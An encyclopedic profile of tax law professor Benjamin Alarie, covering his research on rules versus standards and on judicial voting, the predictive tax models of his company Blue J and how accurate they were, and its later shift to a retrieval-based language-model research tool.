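# Benjamin Alarie: tax law professor, co-founder of Blue J and advocate of legal prediction

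## Legal training, teaching and tax scholarship at Toronto

Benjamin Alarie is a Canadian law professor who teaches tax at the University of Toronto and runs Blue J, a company he co-founded in 2015 that sells AI software for tax research. Outside tax law he is better known for his views on AI. In 2016 he coined the term "legal singularity" for a future in which AI makes the law knowable in advance. Tax is a reasonable place to start predicting legal outcomes because its disputes keep raising the same few questions, and courts have left a long written record of their answers. Years before he co-founded Blue J, Alarie was also counting judges' votes to see how predictable they were.

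### Education and career

Benjamin Alarie's profile at the University of Toronto Faculty of Law lists a BA from Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario (1999), an MA and a JD (the professional law degree) from Toronto (both 2002), and an LLM (a master's degree in law) from Yale (2003). The BA and MA were in economics, according to his own website. After Yale, he clerked for Justice Louise Arbour at the Supreme Court of Canada.

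Toronto's law school hired Alarie in 2004, when he was 26. By his own account, he is one of the youngest people ever to hold a tenure-track post there. The graduating class of 2009 gave him the Alan Mewett QC Prize for teaching, and from 2011 to 2015 he was associate dean in charge of the first-year program. According to the Munk School's 2015 biography, *Ben Alaire* [sic], he also ran the faculty's tax law and policy workshop and had recently finished three years as president of the Canadian Law and Economics Association.

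Alarie has held the Osler Chair in Business Law at the University of Toronto Faculty of Law since 2016. Edward Iacobucci, who works on corporate and competition law, held the chair before he became dean on January 1, 2015, according to his faculty profile. Alarie became a full professor in 2018. He is now on leave and is not taking new graduate students.

### Rules, standards and characterisation questions

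Most of Alarie's later work depends on the distinction between rules and standards, which lawyers learn early. A rule is a legal test whose content lawmakers fix in advance. A filing deadline is a rule, and anyone can check whether a return arrived on time. A standard is a legal test that courts apply case by case, so a taxpayer may not know the answer until a judge gives it.

A courier who drives for one delivery company may be an employee or an independent contractor. If the courier is an employee, the company withholds tax from each payment and the courier can deduct only a short list of expenses. An independent contractor is running a business and can deduct its ordinary costs, such as fuel. A court does not have to accept the term "independent contractor" in the agreement. It looks at who controls the work, who owns the van, and whether the courier stands to make a profit or a loss,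 and it weighs these factors together without treating any one as decisive.

This is a characterisation question, meaning one about which legal category a set of facts falls into. Tax law has many of them, such as whether money put into a company is debt or equity. They are awkward because the facts vary by degree but the answer has to be one category or the other. Two couriers with nearly identical working lives can be classified differently and pay quite different amounts of tax.

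Lawmakers could replace the standard with a rule, for example that anyone who works over 30 hours a week for one firm is an employee. Everyone would then know their status, but the rule would misclassify some people. The choice between rules and standards is largely a choice between uncertainty and misclassification.

### Tax scholarship

Alarie is a co-author of *Canadian Income Tax Law*, a course text and reference work for practitioners. The Peter A. Allard School of Law lists David Duff, Kim Brooks, Geoff Loomer and Lisa Philipps as his co-authors on the fifth edition (2015). A sixth edition followed in 2018, according to his TECHSHOW conference biography. The Supreme Court of Canada has cited the treatise, according to his University of Toronto Faculty of Law profile. Such a citation usually means that judges found the book a reliable statement of existing law, not that they adopted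 its ideas about what the law should be.

In *The Legacy of UK Tax Concepts in Canadian Income Tax Law*, Alarie and Duff (2008) argue that Canadian tax law still shows the influence of British law in two areas.

The first is the meaning of "income". Britain's early income taxes, of 1799 and 1803, shaped the structure of the Canadian tax, and British courts interpreted "income" using two older ideas. One was that income must come from a source, such as a job, a business or a property. The other came from trust law, which separates an asset's yield from the asset. An economist, by contrast, would normally count any gain that leaves a person better off.

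The second inheritance is the British courts' approach to tax cases. They construed tax statutes strictly and characterised transactions and relationships formalistically, by the legal form the parties had chosen more than by the economic substance. Canadian courts adopted both habits. Parliament later countered this approach, notably with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities deny a tax benefit to a transaction that complies with the letter of the law but abuses it. Duff and Alarie conclude that the traditional approach survives, "albeit uneasily", in the courts' continuing emphasis on the text of tax statutes and in the Supreme Court's formalist handling of the anti-avoidance rule.

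The point has some bearing on characterisation questions. When judges go by form, a good lawyer can often secure the desired category by drafting the right documents, and the outcome is fairly easy to foresee. Judges who look to substance consider all the facts, however messy. Duff and Alarie returned to the subject a decade later in a working paper, *Legislated Interpretation and Tax Avoidance in Canadian Income Tax Law* (2018).

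### Studies of judges with Andrew Green

Political scientists who study the US Supreme Court have found that knowing who the judge is helps a good deal in predicting a vote. Justices appointed by Democratic presidents tend to vote differently from those appointed by Republicans. According to the attitudinal model, this is because judges vote at least partly on their own policy preferences. Alarie and Andrew Green, a colleague in Toronto's law faculty, set out to test the model in Canada.

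They began in 2007 with the career of Justice Frank Iacobucci, who sat on the Supreme Court of Canada from 1991 to 2004. He made a good test case because lawyers commonly thought of him as a liberal, above all in criminal law, even though a Progressive Conservative prime minister, Brian Mulroney, had appointed him. They collected the decisions in every case the Court heard from September 1990 until he retired and compared his votes with those of his colleagues.

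Two years later, Alarie and Green (2009) widened the question to the whole bench in *Policy Preference Change and Appointments to the Supreme Court of Canada*. They used all reported decisions on appeals and references heard between September 1982 and June 2005, when 27 justices served. The practical issue was how Canada should choose these judges. Prime ministers appoint them at their discretion, and critics and defenders of this system assumed that a prime minister can predict how a candidate will vote.

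The study measured preferences in two ways. The direct method counted a vote as liberal if it favoured the accused in a criminal appeal, the claimant in a case under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms (Canada's constitutional bill of rights), the union or worker in a labour case, the Aboriginal side in an Aboriginal rights case, or the government in a tax appeal. This gave roughly 10,000 votes to analyse.

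The indirect method does without labels. Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn, two American political scientists, had developed it for the US Supreme Court. It looks only at appeals on which the judges disagreed, of which there were 502, and works roughly like this:

- Each judge has an unknown position on a line, called an ideal point.
- When the Court splits, the model assumes that the judges on one side of the vote sit towards one end of the line and their opponents towards the other.
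- A computer starts from arbitrary values, draws a new value for one unknown given the current values of the rest, and repeats this many times (220,000 in the simpler version, with the first 20,000 thrown away) until the estimates settle.

Judges who keep voting together end up close together, and a judge who often breaks away ends up far from the others.

Justices appointed by Liberal prime ministers voted liberally 43 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38 per cent for Conservative appointees. The gap is statistically significant, and it stayed at about five points after controls for the area of law and the judge's years on the Court, gender, Quebec origin and earlier career. But the appointing party is almost useless for predicting votes. Together with the controls, it explained about 1 per cent of the variation. Both groups also voted liberally less than half the time, so the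 best guess for any given vote would be "conservative" whichever party had appointed the judge.

Newspaper editorials were no better at predicting how the justices would vote. Two other political scientists, C.L. Ostberg and Matthew Wetstein, had scored the justices from editorials published when they were appointed, on a scale from −2 (very conservative) to +2 (very liberal). The full range of that scale was associated with a difference of only six points in liberal voting. Even this effect depended on which score was used for Claire L'Heureux-Dubé, who had one for criminal law and a very different one for civil liberties. It was no longer statistically significant when her civil liberties score replaced her criminal law score.

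Alarie and Green tested whether a prime minister can foresee how a judge will vote in the first year. They found a moderate correlation between the appointing prime minister's party and first-year votes in criminal appeals (0.41, significant only at the 90 per cent level). In Charter cases outside criminal law, the ones that politicians argue about most, the correlation between newspaper scores and votes ran opposite to the expected direction. They also traced each of the 27 judges over time in three sets of cases. Of the 81 resulting readings, 25 moved in a liberal direction, 29 moved in a conservative one and 27 showed no trend.

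Iacobucci's record in these figures is rather ordinary and does not match his reputation. He voted liberally in 40 per cent of the appeals and 37 per cent of the criminal ones, though he became somewhat more liberal over time. Arbour, for whom Alarie had clerked, had one of the most liberal records on the Court, at 54 per cent.

L'Heureux-Dubé was the hardest judge to place on a single line from left to right. She sided with the accused in only 21 per cent of criminal appeals, the lowest share on the Court, but with labour in 66 per cent of labour cases, the highest. When the authors removed her votes and ran the indirect method again, the order of the judges appointed before 1985 roughly reversed. This is a serious weakness in the method, at least for this court, and they reported it as one. *Charter Decisions in the McLachlin Era*, a later paper by Alarie and Green, similarly found that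 several justices voted quite differently in equality cases than in criminal ones.

The 2009 study found Canadian judges hard to predict from their politics, which does not mean that cases are hard to predict. The only information the regressions used about an appeal was its area of law. They left out the facts of the dispute, which a lawyer would look at first. The sample was also limited, because the Court selects most of the appeals it hears, which tend to be the difficult ones, and the chief justice decides which judges sit on each. In a post for the University of Toronto Faculty of Law, Alarie cautioned that judges from another period or another appointments system might behave differently.

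American justices are much easier to place ideologically than Canadian ones. In *Should They All Just Get Along?*, Alarie and Green noted that the Canadian court was unanimous about 60 per cent of the time and the American court about 40 per cent. They proposed classifying courts by how ideologically committed the judges are and how much they cooperate. They did not treat agreement as a virtue in itself, because judges may agree after reasoning their way to a common answer, but they may also be trading votes across cases or have started out with similar views.

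That scheme grew into Alarie and Green's 2017 book, *Commitment and Cooperation on High Courts*, which argues that a court's institutions largely determine how much its judges' politics show in their decisions. The book compares the highest courts of Australia, Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly using a database of decisions from around 1970 to the early 2000s. The political scientist Lee Epstein sets out the results in a 2019 review, *How Institutions Structure Judicial Behaviour*. Where politicians dominate a contentious appointments process, as in the United States, judges' ideology affects their votes consistently across areas of law. In India, where the justices essentially choose their own colleagues, the effects of ideology are close to unpredictable.

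The choice of panel can also affect the outcome of a case. The US Supreme Court always sits with all nine justices, but a Canadian chief justice can assign five, seven or nine. If nine judges would split six to three, the three dissenters would win on a panel of five with any two of the others. In joint work, Alarie counted how often such a reversal was possible. He also found that chief justices passed up the chance to influence the result, by using a larger panel than they had to, only about a third of the time. In Canada, left-of-centre chief justices tended to put more liberal judges on the panels for prominent cases.

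Epstein expected the book to become a classic, but she criticized its data, which were by then nearly two decades old and covered only courts that write in English, mostly in common-law systems. She also thought the authors had said too little about the experimental evidence that judges, like everyone else, rely on intuition and sympathy, though she admitted to the same fault in her own work.

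## How Blue J began and how its first software predicted tax rulings

### The Watson contest

In late 2014 the dean's office at Toronto's law school called Alarie at the last minute and asked him to help judge a student competition. He had heard nothing about it at the law school before that call. The students were building applications for Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Sorensen writes in *Big law is having its Uber moment* that the university's computer scientists chose law because its fees are high and much of the work is repetitive.

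*Law and computer science collaborate to change the future of legal research* (Haikara, 2015) gives the earliest account of what followed. Alarie judged five legal apps, including Ross, a research assistant that became Toronto's entry in IBM's contest. None of the five dealt with tax, and he thought one should. He took the idea to two computer scientists, Steve Engels and Paul Gries, and to the law school's dean, Edward Iacobucci. By April 2015 the project had a name, Blue J Legal, and a working demonstration. Alarie, a student and two other law professors, Anthony Niblett and Albert Yoon, were supplying the legal knowledge, and three computer science students were helping to build the software. Niblett later told Etopia News (2016) that "Blue" stands for the University of Toronto and "J" is the letter that follows a judge's name in Canadian documents.

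On its website, Blue J now gives a different account that leaves out the contest. In that version, Alarie wondered about the future of tax law while he was associate dean, then taught a course on AI and law, then founded the company in 2015. In *How Technology Is Shaping Tax Jobs of the Future*, a 2021 Tax Notes podcast, Alarie traced the idea to a committee he co-chaired on reforming the law school's curriculum, which got him thinking about what lawyers would need to know decades later.

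All three of these accounts may well be true, but the 2015 report is the closest to the events, and only the contest explains why the first version ran on Watson. The fourth founder was Brett Janssen, who is now the chief technology officer. U of T Magazine's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Lawyer* names him alongside the three professors.

### From Watson to the company's own models

The team gave Watson legislation, academic publications and bulletins from the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority. A user described a worker's situation, and Watson returned possible answers with a confidence rating for each. Sorensen paraphrases Alarie as calling the early results "clunky". Niblett told Law Times that the team was still learning how to train Watson. The team had trouble getting it to account for overruled cases and the hierarchy of courts, and it was of little use where case law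 was thin, as in parts of constitutional law. Sharon Baker, a law librarian at the university, worried that people would rely on the confidence rating instead of doing their own analysis.

Question answering is poorly suited to characterisation questions. A search of legal texts can find many passages about who owned the tools, but the answer depends on how judges weigh that fact against all the others. No passage gives those weights, so they have to come from comparing many decisions.

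By July 2016 the company was doing this with 600 Canadian decisions on whether a worker was an employee or an independent contractor, and three of the Big Four accounting firms were trying out the software. The three professors published an article on the approach that year, *Using Machine Learning to Predict Outcomes in Tax Law*. Niblett's CV lists it and a 2017 paper, *Regulation by Machine* (Niblett, 2024).

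Alarie and Griffin (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code*, describe how the company built its models. For employee or contractor, the steps are roughly these:

1. Legal researchers collect the past decisions on the question.
2. They read each one and code its facts as variables, such as who set the hours, who owned the equipment and whether the worker could lose money. They also record the outcome.
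3. Data scientists set some of the cases aside.
4. They fit a range of models to the remaining cases. This is supervised machine learning, in which a computer learns to classify new examples from old ones that come with the right answer attached.
5. They test the models on the cases they set aside, and choose one that predicts well and also makes sense to lawyers.
6. A user answers questions about a new worker, and the software returns "employee" or "contractor" with a confidence level, a short explanation and a list of similar cases.

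Step 2 takes a lot of human work. For a later model that predicts whether a business arrangement counts as a partnership, Alarie, Griffin and Yan (2021) found 203 American decisions going back to 1949. They dropped 34, mostly because the judgment gave too few facts or the court had decided the case on another ground. They identified at least 30 factors in the remaining 169 that could affect the result.

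The weight the models give a fact depends on the other facts in the case, and a lawyer's checklist would miss this. In insurance cases, for instance, it normally matters whether a company used actuarial methods to set its premiums, but this matters less if the money travels in a circle between the insurer and the insured.

### Changing one fact

Alarie explained the method to American tax practitioners in a five-part series for Bloomberg that began with *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1* (Alarie, 2018). As the title suggests, he hoped that a good enough model would make a standard nearly as easy to apply as a rule.

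The third part discusses the case of Juan Ramirez, a radio host and station manager in San Antonio, Texas. Ramirez found his own sponsors, agreed fees with them and promoted their products on air. His employer, the Univision network, sent the invoices. He reported the $82,000 he earned this way as freelance income, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, said he had earned it as an employee.

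On the real facts, Alarie's model predicted "independent contractor" with 95 per cent confidence, which was also the Tax Court's answer. He then changed the facts so that Univision decided when and where Ramirez met sponsors and required weekly reports. The prediction stayed the same, but confidence fell to 66 per cent. When he also had Univision pick the sponsors, the prediction changed to "employee" with 68 per cent confidence.

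The court had already ruled, so the 95 per cent was not a forecast. The altered versions are more useful to a lawyer, because they indicate which facts a client should change before signing a contract, or prove at trial. They can also show that an argument is hardly worth making. The last part of the series, which Blue J (2019) republished, concerns a Florida couple who wanted a profit on land taxed as a capital gain. They argued that new land-use restrictions had turned their development project into an investment. When Alarie adjusted the facts to give them partial credit for this, the model's confidence that they would lose fell only from 94 to 92 per cent.

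In a more consequential example, Alarie and Gardhouse (2021) examined how California's Proposition 22 would affect the federal tax status of Uber drivers. Voters passed the measure in 2020, after Uber had spent millions supporting it. It let the company treat its drivers as contractors under state employment law if it gave them certain benefits, but federal tax law uses a different test. For a part-time driver who took full advantage of Uber's flexible 2020 contract, the model predicted contractor status with 83 per cent confidence. Guaranteed minimum pay and expenses lowered this to 67 per cent. Adding healthcare benefits changed the prediction to employee status, with 65 per cent confidence, so winning the vote may have weakened Uber's tax position.

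### How accurate were the models?

Alarie presented the Canadian worker model at Osgoode Hall Law School, and York University published an account of the talk. He and his colleagues had divided hundreds of Tax Court of Canada decisions into a larger set for training the model and a smaller set for testing it. The model predicted over 90 per cent of the test cases correctly, and the predictions it got wrong had low confidence ratings.

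This is out-of-sample accuracy, the share of correct predictions on cases that the model was not trained on. It is the company's most relevant figure for a client, whose case is also new to the model. The pattern in the mistakes is also useful, because if errors cluster at low confidence, a lawyer can rely on a prediction made with 95 per cent confidence and treat one at 55 per cent as a sign that the case could go either way.

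According to Alarie and Gardhouse, the American worker model agreed with the courts 97 per cent of the time "over the entire database of decisions". That database presumably includes the cases the company used to train the model. A list of all 361 cases and their outcomes would agree with the courts 100 per cent of the time, but it could not predict the outcome of a new case. The 97 per cent therefore measures how well the model fits past decisions, and does not show an improvement on the 90 per cent.

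The company's average across all its tax models, which Alarie and Griffin put at 94.7 per cent, is harder to interpret. They call it an agreement rate and say they test their models on held-back cases, but they do not say which cases went into the average. They also report that users disagreed with the predicted outcome less than 2 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because most users would not have known the right answer when they asked.

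These accuracy figures also need to be compared with a baseline, the score from always guessing the more common outcome. In the American worker cases, the courts found that the worker was an employee in 183 of 361 cases, so always guessing "employee" would be right 50.7 per cent of the time. Alarie reported that his American models in general were over 90 per cent accurate on cases not used to train them. If the worker model did about that well, it was extracting a great deal of information from the facts.

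Other tax questions are much more lopsided. Taxpayers sometimes try to assign income they have earned for services to a related company, and Alarie and Griffin found that this had succeeded in only 5.8 per cent of rulings. Always predicting failure would therefore be right about 94 per cent of the time. A model with 94 per cent accuracy would do no better, although its probabilities might still help to identify the rare exceptions.

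The tests also share the limitation that their facts come from judgments. A judge who has decided that a worker is an employee will tend to write up the facts that support this conclusion, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A lawyer advising a client before trial has to guess which facts the court will accept, so accuracy in practice is probably lower than in the tests.

### The economic substance model

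The fourth part of the Bloomberg series covers the economic substance doctrine. Under this doctrine, American courts disregard a transaction for tax purposes unless, apart from saving tax, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose. Whether a transaction passes this test is harder to decide than a worker's status, because the test concerns motives and promoters design tax shelters to look like ordinary business. A taxpayer who loses owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 per cent or more.

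Alarie built the model from the factors that courts and the IRS mention most often. These factors include whether the taxpayer negotiated the price, whether everyone involved was free to use the cash they received, whether the taxpayer expected a profit before tax, and whether the deal cost more to carry out than its stated purpose required.

In one of Alarie's examples, a taxpayer leased "stamp masters", colour separations for printing stamps, with an alleged value of over $280,000. The stamp masters earned $14 in two years, but the taxpayer claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and credits. The model predicted a finding of "no economic substance" with 92 per cent confidence. When Alarie changed the facts to include a real prospect of profit, its confidence fell only to 77 per cent, because so much else about the deal looked like a sham.

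Unnecessary transaction costs were the most significant factor he tested. Across 50 decisions going back to 2013, they moved the prediction towards "no economic substance" by an average of 12 percentage points, with a range of 5 to 20 points depending on the other facts. Tax advisers already knew that high fees look bad, but few could have said how bad or in which cases they would matter.

### Forecasts in public: "Blue J Predicts"

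In June 2021 Alarie and his staff began a monthly column, "Blue J Predicts", in the trade publication *Tax Notes*. Predicting cases before the courts decide them is a better test of the software than any sample of past cases held back from training, because nobody coding the facts can be influenced by knowing the outcome.

The first column discussed Cross Refined Coal, a company that bought coal from a power plant, refined it and sold it back for less than it had paid. The business made money only because of federal tax credits. The IRS argued that a venture with no hope of a pretax profit could not be a genuine partnership. It lost in the Tax Court and appealed. Alarie and colleagues predicted with 90 per cent confidence that the IRS would lose the appeal.

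They also looked for the points on which the appeal depended. When they gave the IRS its preferred version of all four disputed facts, the prediction switched to "no partnership", at 69 per cent. Then they took these back one at a time:

- If the tax credits counted as profits, the taxpayer won, with 80 per cent confidence.
- If the investors' contributions were more than trivial, the taxpayer won, but only just (57 per cent).
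- If the investors shared the risk of loss, or if their money was equity and not debt, the IRS still narrowly won (59 per cent in each case).

So the IRS had to win on both of the first two points. In August 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the taxpayer. It held that partnerships can legitimately pursue an activity that tax credits make profitable, as TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Predicts Tax Credits That Bond a Partnership* (2022) recounts. The model had ranked that issue first, although the judges had spent a good deal of the oral argument on it before the column appeared.

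The column's own reviews give limited information about its accuracy. The January 2022 review discusses the seven columns of 2021 but doesn't count right and wrong predictions, and several of the appeals were still pending. A year later, *The Rise of the Robotic Tax Analyst* (Alarie, 2023) reported that eight of the ten columns in 2022 had made explicit predictions, of which six were right and two were awaiting a ruling. The other two columns mostly avoided a prediction because the facts were too uncertain. But at least three of the ten columns returned to cases that an appeals court had already decided, so the six correct predictions were not all forecasts.

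A fairer test is to take only the calls that came before the appeals court's ruling. For five of them the result is known:

| Case and date of call | Prediction | Confidence | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross Refined Coal, June 2021 | Partnership is genuine; IRS loses | 90% | IRS lost |
| Reserve Mechanical, August 2021 | Company is not a valid insurer; its appeal fails | 77% | Appeal failed |
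| Aspro, October 2021 | Customary management fees are deductible | 74% | Taxpayer lost |
| Olsen, February 2022 | Taxpayer was not running a trade or business | 86–95% | Taxpayer lost |
| Skolnick, August 2022 | Ruling against horse breeders stands | 81% | Ruling stood |

The confidence levels sometimes applied to a narrower question than the headline suggested. Blue J Legal's *Captive Insurance Appeal In Reserve Mechanical Will Likely Fail* (2021) assumed for the sake of analysis that the company would win on two other issues, either of which could have defeated its appeal, so its real chances were worse than the 77 per cent implies. The Skolnick result comes from a follow-up by Alarie, Condon and Rahman, *Unbridled Losses* (2023), which presents the ruling as further evidence of the software's predictive power.

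Aspro was the case the column got wrong. The company had deducted "management fees" that it paid to its shareholders, and the Tax Court had refused the deduction. TaxProf Blog summarised the column's prediction in its headline, *Blue J Predicts With 74% Confidence That 8th Circuit Will Find Customary/Usual*. In April 2022 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the Tax Court, as KPMG's *Eighth Circuit* (2022) reported. Alarie and his co-author had modelled whether the fees were "ordinary and necessary", a question the judges barely discussed. In *Disguised Distributions and Management Fees*, Alarie and Yan (2022) conceded that this seemed to make their original analysis moot, but argued that Aspro would have done better if it had considered the model's factors when planning its taxes. Strictly speaking, the prediction was never tested, but a client who had relied on it would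 have lost. The 2023 tally does not record it as a miss.

Blue J predicted four of the five cases correctly, but someone who knew no tax law could have got all five right by always betting on the lower court. In all four successes Blue J predicted that the lower court's ruling would stand, and in Aspro, the one it got wrong, it favoured the side that had lost below. Five cases are far too few to show that the models were poor, but they do not show much skill either. The held-back tests remain the better evidence that the method works.

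### The products and their limits

The company sold the Canadian tax models as Tax Foresight. Thomson Reuters (2016) announced in November 2016 that it would distribute the software. In CPA Canada's *How AI can predict tax outcomes* (2018), an accountant said the software cut his research time by at least half when he was looking into whether a company was carrying on business in Canada.

Employment Foresight followed in November 2017. When Blue J's staff showed the worker model to tax lawyers at big firms, the lawyers kept asking them to show it to the employment group too, and the staff had to explain that they had trained it only on tax cases. The new product covered questions such as how much notice an employer must give before a layoff, which affects about 800,000 Canadian workers a year, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T legal startup adds employment law tool*.

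Customers also used the predictions to negotiate settlements. In a 2020 interview with Tax Notes, Alarie said that parties with a strong case would show their opponents a report putting their own chance of winning at 95 per cent, and ask whether the opponents still wanted to go to court. The opponents would run their own analysis on the same system and often became more willing to settle. Alarie also thought advisers could use the software to match a plan to a client's tolerance for risk, since a cautious client might want an 80 per cent chance of success while a bold one might accept 51 per cent.

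The main limit on the business was coverage. Users had to find the module that matched their problem, and the software could not help if the company had not built one. Building a module required finding the decisions, reading them and coding their facts by hand, and was feasible only where courts had ruled on the same question many times. Alarie and Griffin thought dozens of tax issues met this condition, but many of the questions tax advisers regularly face do not, such as what a new provision means or which form a client has to file. Better predictions would not have helped with those questions, and Blue J could not offer to answer tax questions in general until it rebuilt its product on language models.

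## Blue J's move to language models, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 hundreds of firms subscribed to Blue J's predictive software, but many users had stopped opening it. In an interview on the Product Market Fit Show podcast, *He "kind of" had PMF for 8 years*, Alarie said that a tax adviser would like the software when it covered their question, then forget about it after a few questions it didn't cover.

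The old models covered only a few questions but were accurate on them. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to questions, could attempt any tax question, but they were much less reliable and might make up an answer.

### The decision to rebuild

Alarie was testing a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in the fall of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In January 2023, when the dean of the law school visited his office, he asked ChatGPT to describe her. It wrote a confident biography that was partly right and partly invented. The dean found this "kind of scary", VentureBeat reports. Alarie went ahead with language models anyway and persuaded his board, arguing that additional predictive models would never fix the product's main limitation, its narrow coverage.

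Alarie put the old software into maintenance mode, so Blue J kept it up to date but built no new models. He gave the company's roughly fifty people the first six months of 2023 to build something that could answer any question about US federal income tax. The United States was the biggest market, and Blue J already had access to the library of the publisher Tax Notes.

They had a working version by the end of June and launched it in August 2023. Alarie has called it "super janky". Answers took 90 seconds, and about half had something wrong with them. Users couldn't ask follow-up questions, so anyone unhappy with an answer had to reword the question and wait again. Even so, by the end of the year the product had just over US$2 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions).

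VentureBeat reports that the old product's revenue had stalled at that same US$2 million, and so credits the rebuild with a twelvefold rise. Alarie said on the podcast that the old product had reached over US$5 million. His figure is more likely to be right, and it makes the early growth smaller.

During 2024 Blue J moved to newer OpenAI models, improved its search and made the product conversational, and the wait for an answer fell to about 15 seconds. Early that year Alarie gave a demonstration to about 150 people at the Canada Revenue Agency and asked the audience for a question. One man offered a problem that had taken his colleagues two weeks. He walked up to the screen, read the answer line by line and said it matched theirs.

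### How the system answers a question

Engineers call the design retrieval-augmented generation: the software looks things up first and writes second. OpenAI's *Blue J's approach for scaling fast in complex, regulated domains* (2025), a customer story and so partly an advertisement, gives the fullest description. Together with Alarie's account, it suggests the following sequence:

1. The user types a question in plain words. OpenAI's example is about the "SALT torpedo", a band of income in which a 2025 US tax act gradually withdraws a deduction for state and local taxes, so that each extra dollar earned is taxed unusually heavily.
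2. The software searches a library of millions of documents, including statutes, rulings, court decisions and expert commentary. Blue J licenses material from Tax Notes and from IBFD, an Amsterdam-based foundation that covers more than 220 jurisdictions. The company splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the search can find a relevant passage even if its wording differs from the question's.
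3. A language model receives the question together with the passages and drafts an answer from them. In August 2025 this model was GPT-4.1.
4. The answer appears with citations in the text and a list of sources. The user can open these and ask a follow-up question.
5. A user who thinks the answer is wrong can click a "disagree" button. GPT-4.1 helps to sort these complaints by type of problem, tax topic and likely cause, and the staff look for patterns, such as weak answers on partnerships.

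Blue J's tax experts also test the system. Their head, Susan Massey, spent 13 years in the IRS's legal office. Before adopting a new model, the company runs it on more than 350 prompts about American, Canadian and British tax law, and checks whether it follows instructions, keeps to its sources and writes clearly. Some of the company's test questions come from real users, and the experts have worked out the correct answers to them.

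This design is much easier to keep current than the old one. The company used to have to code the facts of a new court decision and retrain a model, but now it only has to add the decision to the library. By the time Congress passed the 2025 act, the staff had spent six weeks working through its effects, and users saw updated answers within hours of the signing.

Alarie concedes that ChatGPT and its rivals often answer tax questions well. But he objects that they rely on the open web, where much of the guidance is out of date, while the best commentary is behind paywalls. A short trial in TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Offers Complimentary Academic Licenses* (2026) gives him some support, though the blog carries advertising for Blue J. The blogger found that Blue J picked up regulations on business losses that general models tend to miss, and thought that access to Tax Notes made a big difference.

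### Where it fails

If the search misses the document that settles the question, the model drafts its answer from the other documents retrieved, and its citations may be real but irrelevant. The model can also misread a passage or fabricate information. Blue J has made fabrications rarer but has not eliminated them, according to VentureBeat. It has also trained its models to indicate when they cannot answer.

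Such an admission helps when the library has nothing on a question. It is less useful when the law is unsettled, because there may be plenty of material that conflicts. Neither VentureBeat nor OpenAI describes how the system handles this. The TaxProf blogger found the system helpful on a recent international tax agreement that had attracted more commentary than law, but that is one user's impression. The old software was arguably better here. It gave a probability for a courier whose status was doubtful, and Blue J had checked its predictions against decided cases. A language model can set out the authorities on both sides, but any odds it offers haven't been tested in the same way.

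In CalCPA's *AI Sounds Smart*, Celia Lau, a California tax partner, describes putting the same questions to two popular AI tax research platforms, apparently in the summer of 2025. She often got confident answers that contradicted each other. One question concerned a business that wanted to elect into a California tax for 2025 but had missed the June payment, and so could no longer make the election. One platform wrongly answered that the business would owe penalties and interest, and cited sources that did not exist or did not support this. When she objected, it supplied more bad citations. Lau does not name the platforms, so her account is evidence about this type of product, not about Blue J in particular. She expected that both had improved since.

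### What the quality figures measure

Blue J's best-known quality figure is that users mark fewer than 1 in 700 answers as wrong, a dispute rate of about 0.14 per cent. In its spring 2026 profile, U of T Magazine wrote that users report accurate results for 99.9 per cent of queries. That is almost certainly the share of answers that users did not dispute, since 699 out of 700 rounds to 99.9 per cent.

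The two are very different. People mostly ask Blue J questions they don't know the answer to, so they cannot dispute what it tells them. Others will notice a mistake but not bother to click.

A second published figure suggests how large the gap between wrong and disputed answers could be. Jackman Law's *U of T spinout led by Benjamin Alarie raises $167-million* (2025) quotes the *Globe and Mail* as saying that by December 2024 Blue J's answers were "95-per-cent-plus accurate". The quoted passage doesn't explain who graded the answers or how. If accuracy was exactly 95 per cent, 35 of every 700 answers were wrong, and users disputed at most one of those 35. Both figures can be true, because the rate of disputed answers doesn't measure accuracy.

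There seems to be no published outside test of Blue J itself. The closest thing is Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which tested 18 general AI models in September 2026 on 193 research questions, mostly about US corporate tax. The models could search the web and look up legal texts. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each question, with about 24 items on average, and marked some items as essential. An AI judge then graded the answers:

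task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score is the weighted share of items the answer got right, and it drops to zero if the answer misses any essential item. Citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real and authoritative, so an answer whose citations are all false loses 30 per cent of its score.

The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 77.6 per cent but satisfied the whole checklist on only 49.2 per cent of questions. Answers typically earned most of the points but left out something necessary. On one sample question, about state taxes in New York and California, 12 of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those missed the same point about partners who receive credits from more than one business. A dispute rate doesn't capture this kind of error, because few users will click "disagree" when an answer omits a point they don't know about.

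Blue J might do better or worse than these models. It has a better library, and its users' everyday questions are probably easier. But Claude Fable 5.1 took about 29 minutes and cost about US$13 per question, while Blue J answers in seconds and charges roughly US$1,500 a year per user for unlimited questions. Blue J could settle this by letting an outside body run such a test and publish the results.

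Legal AI vendors have had to weaken strong claims before. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that LexisNexis had changed the title of a 2024 post to promise "trustworthy" citations instead of "hallucination-free" ones. Most vendors in the survey, which did not include Blue J, now avoid promising that their tools never invent anything.

### Funding, customers and partners

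Whatever its true accuracy, the new product sold far better than the old one.

| Date | Customers | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Fewer than 100 | Just over US$2 million |
| End of 2024 | About 1,200 | Just under US$9 million |
| Autumn 2025 | About 3,400 | Mid-20s of millions (US$) |
| Spring 2026 | Nearly 5,000 | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | 6,500 | "Mid eight-figures" |

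The first three rows are Alarie's figures from the podcast and cover only the language-model product. Sources sometimes give different counts. OpenAI reported more than 3,000 firms for August 2025, but *AI tax firm Blue J's valuation jumps past $1B with new investment* (Balakrishnan, 2026) gives about 2,500.

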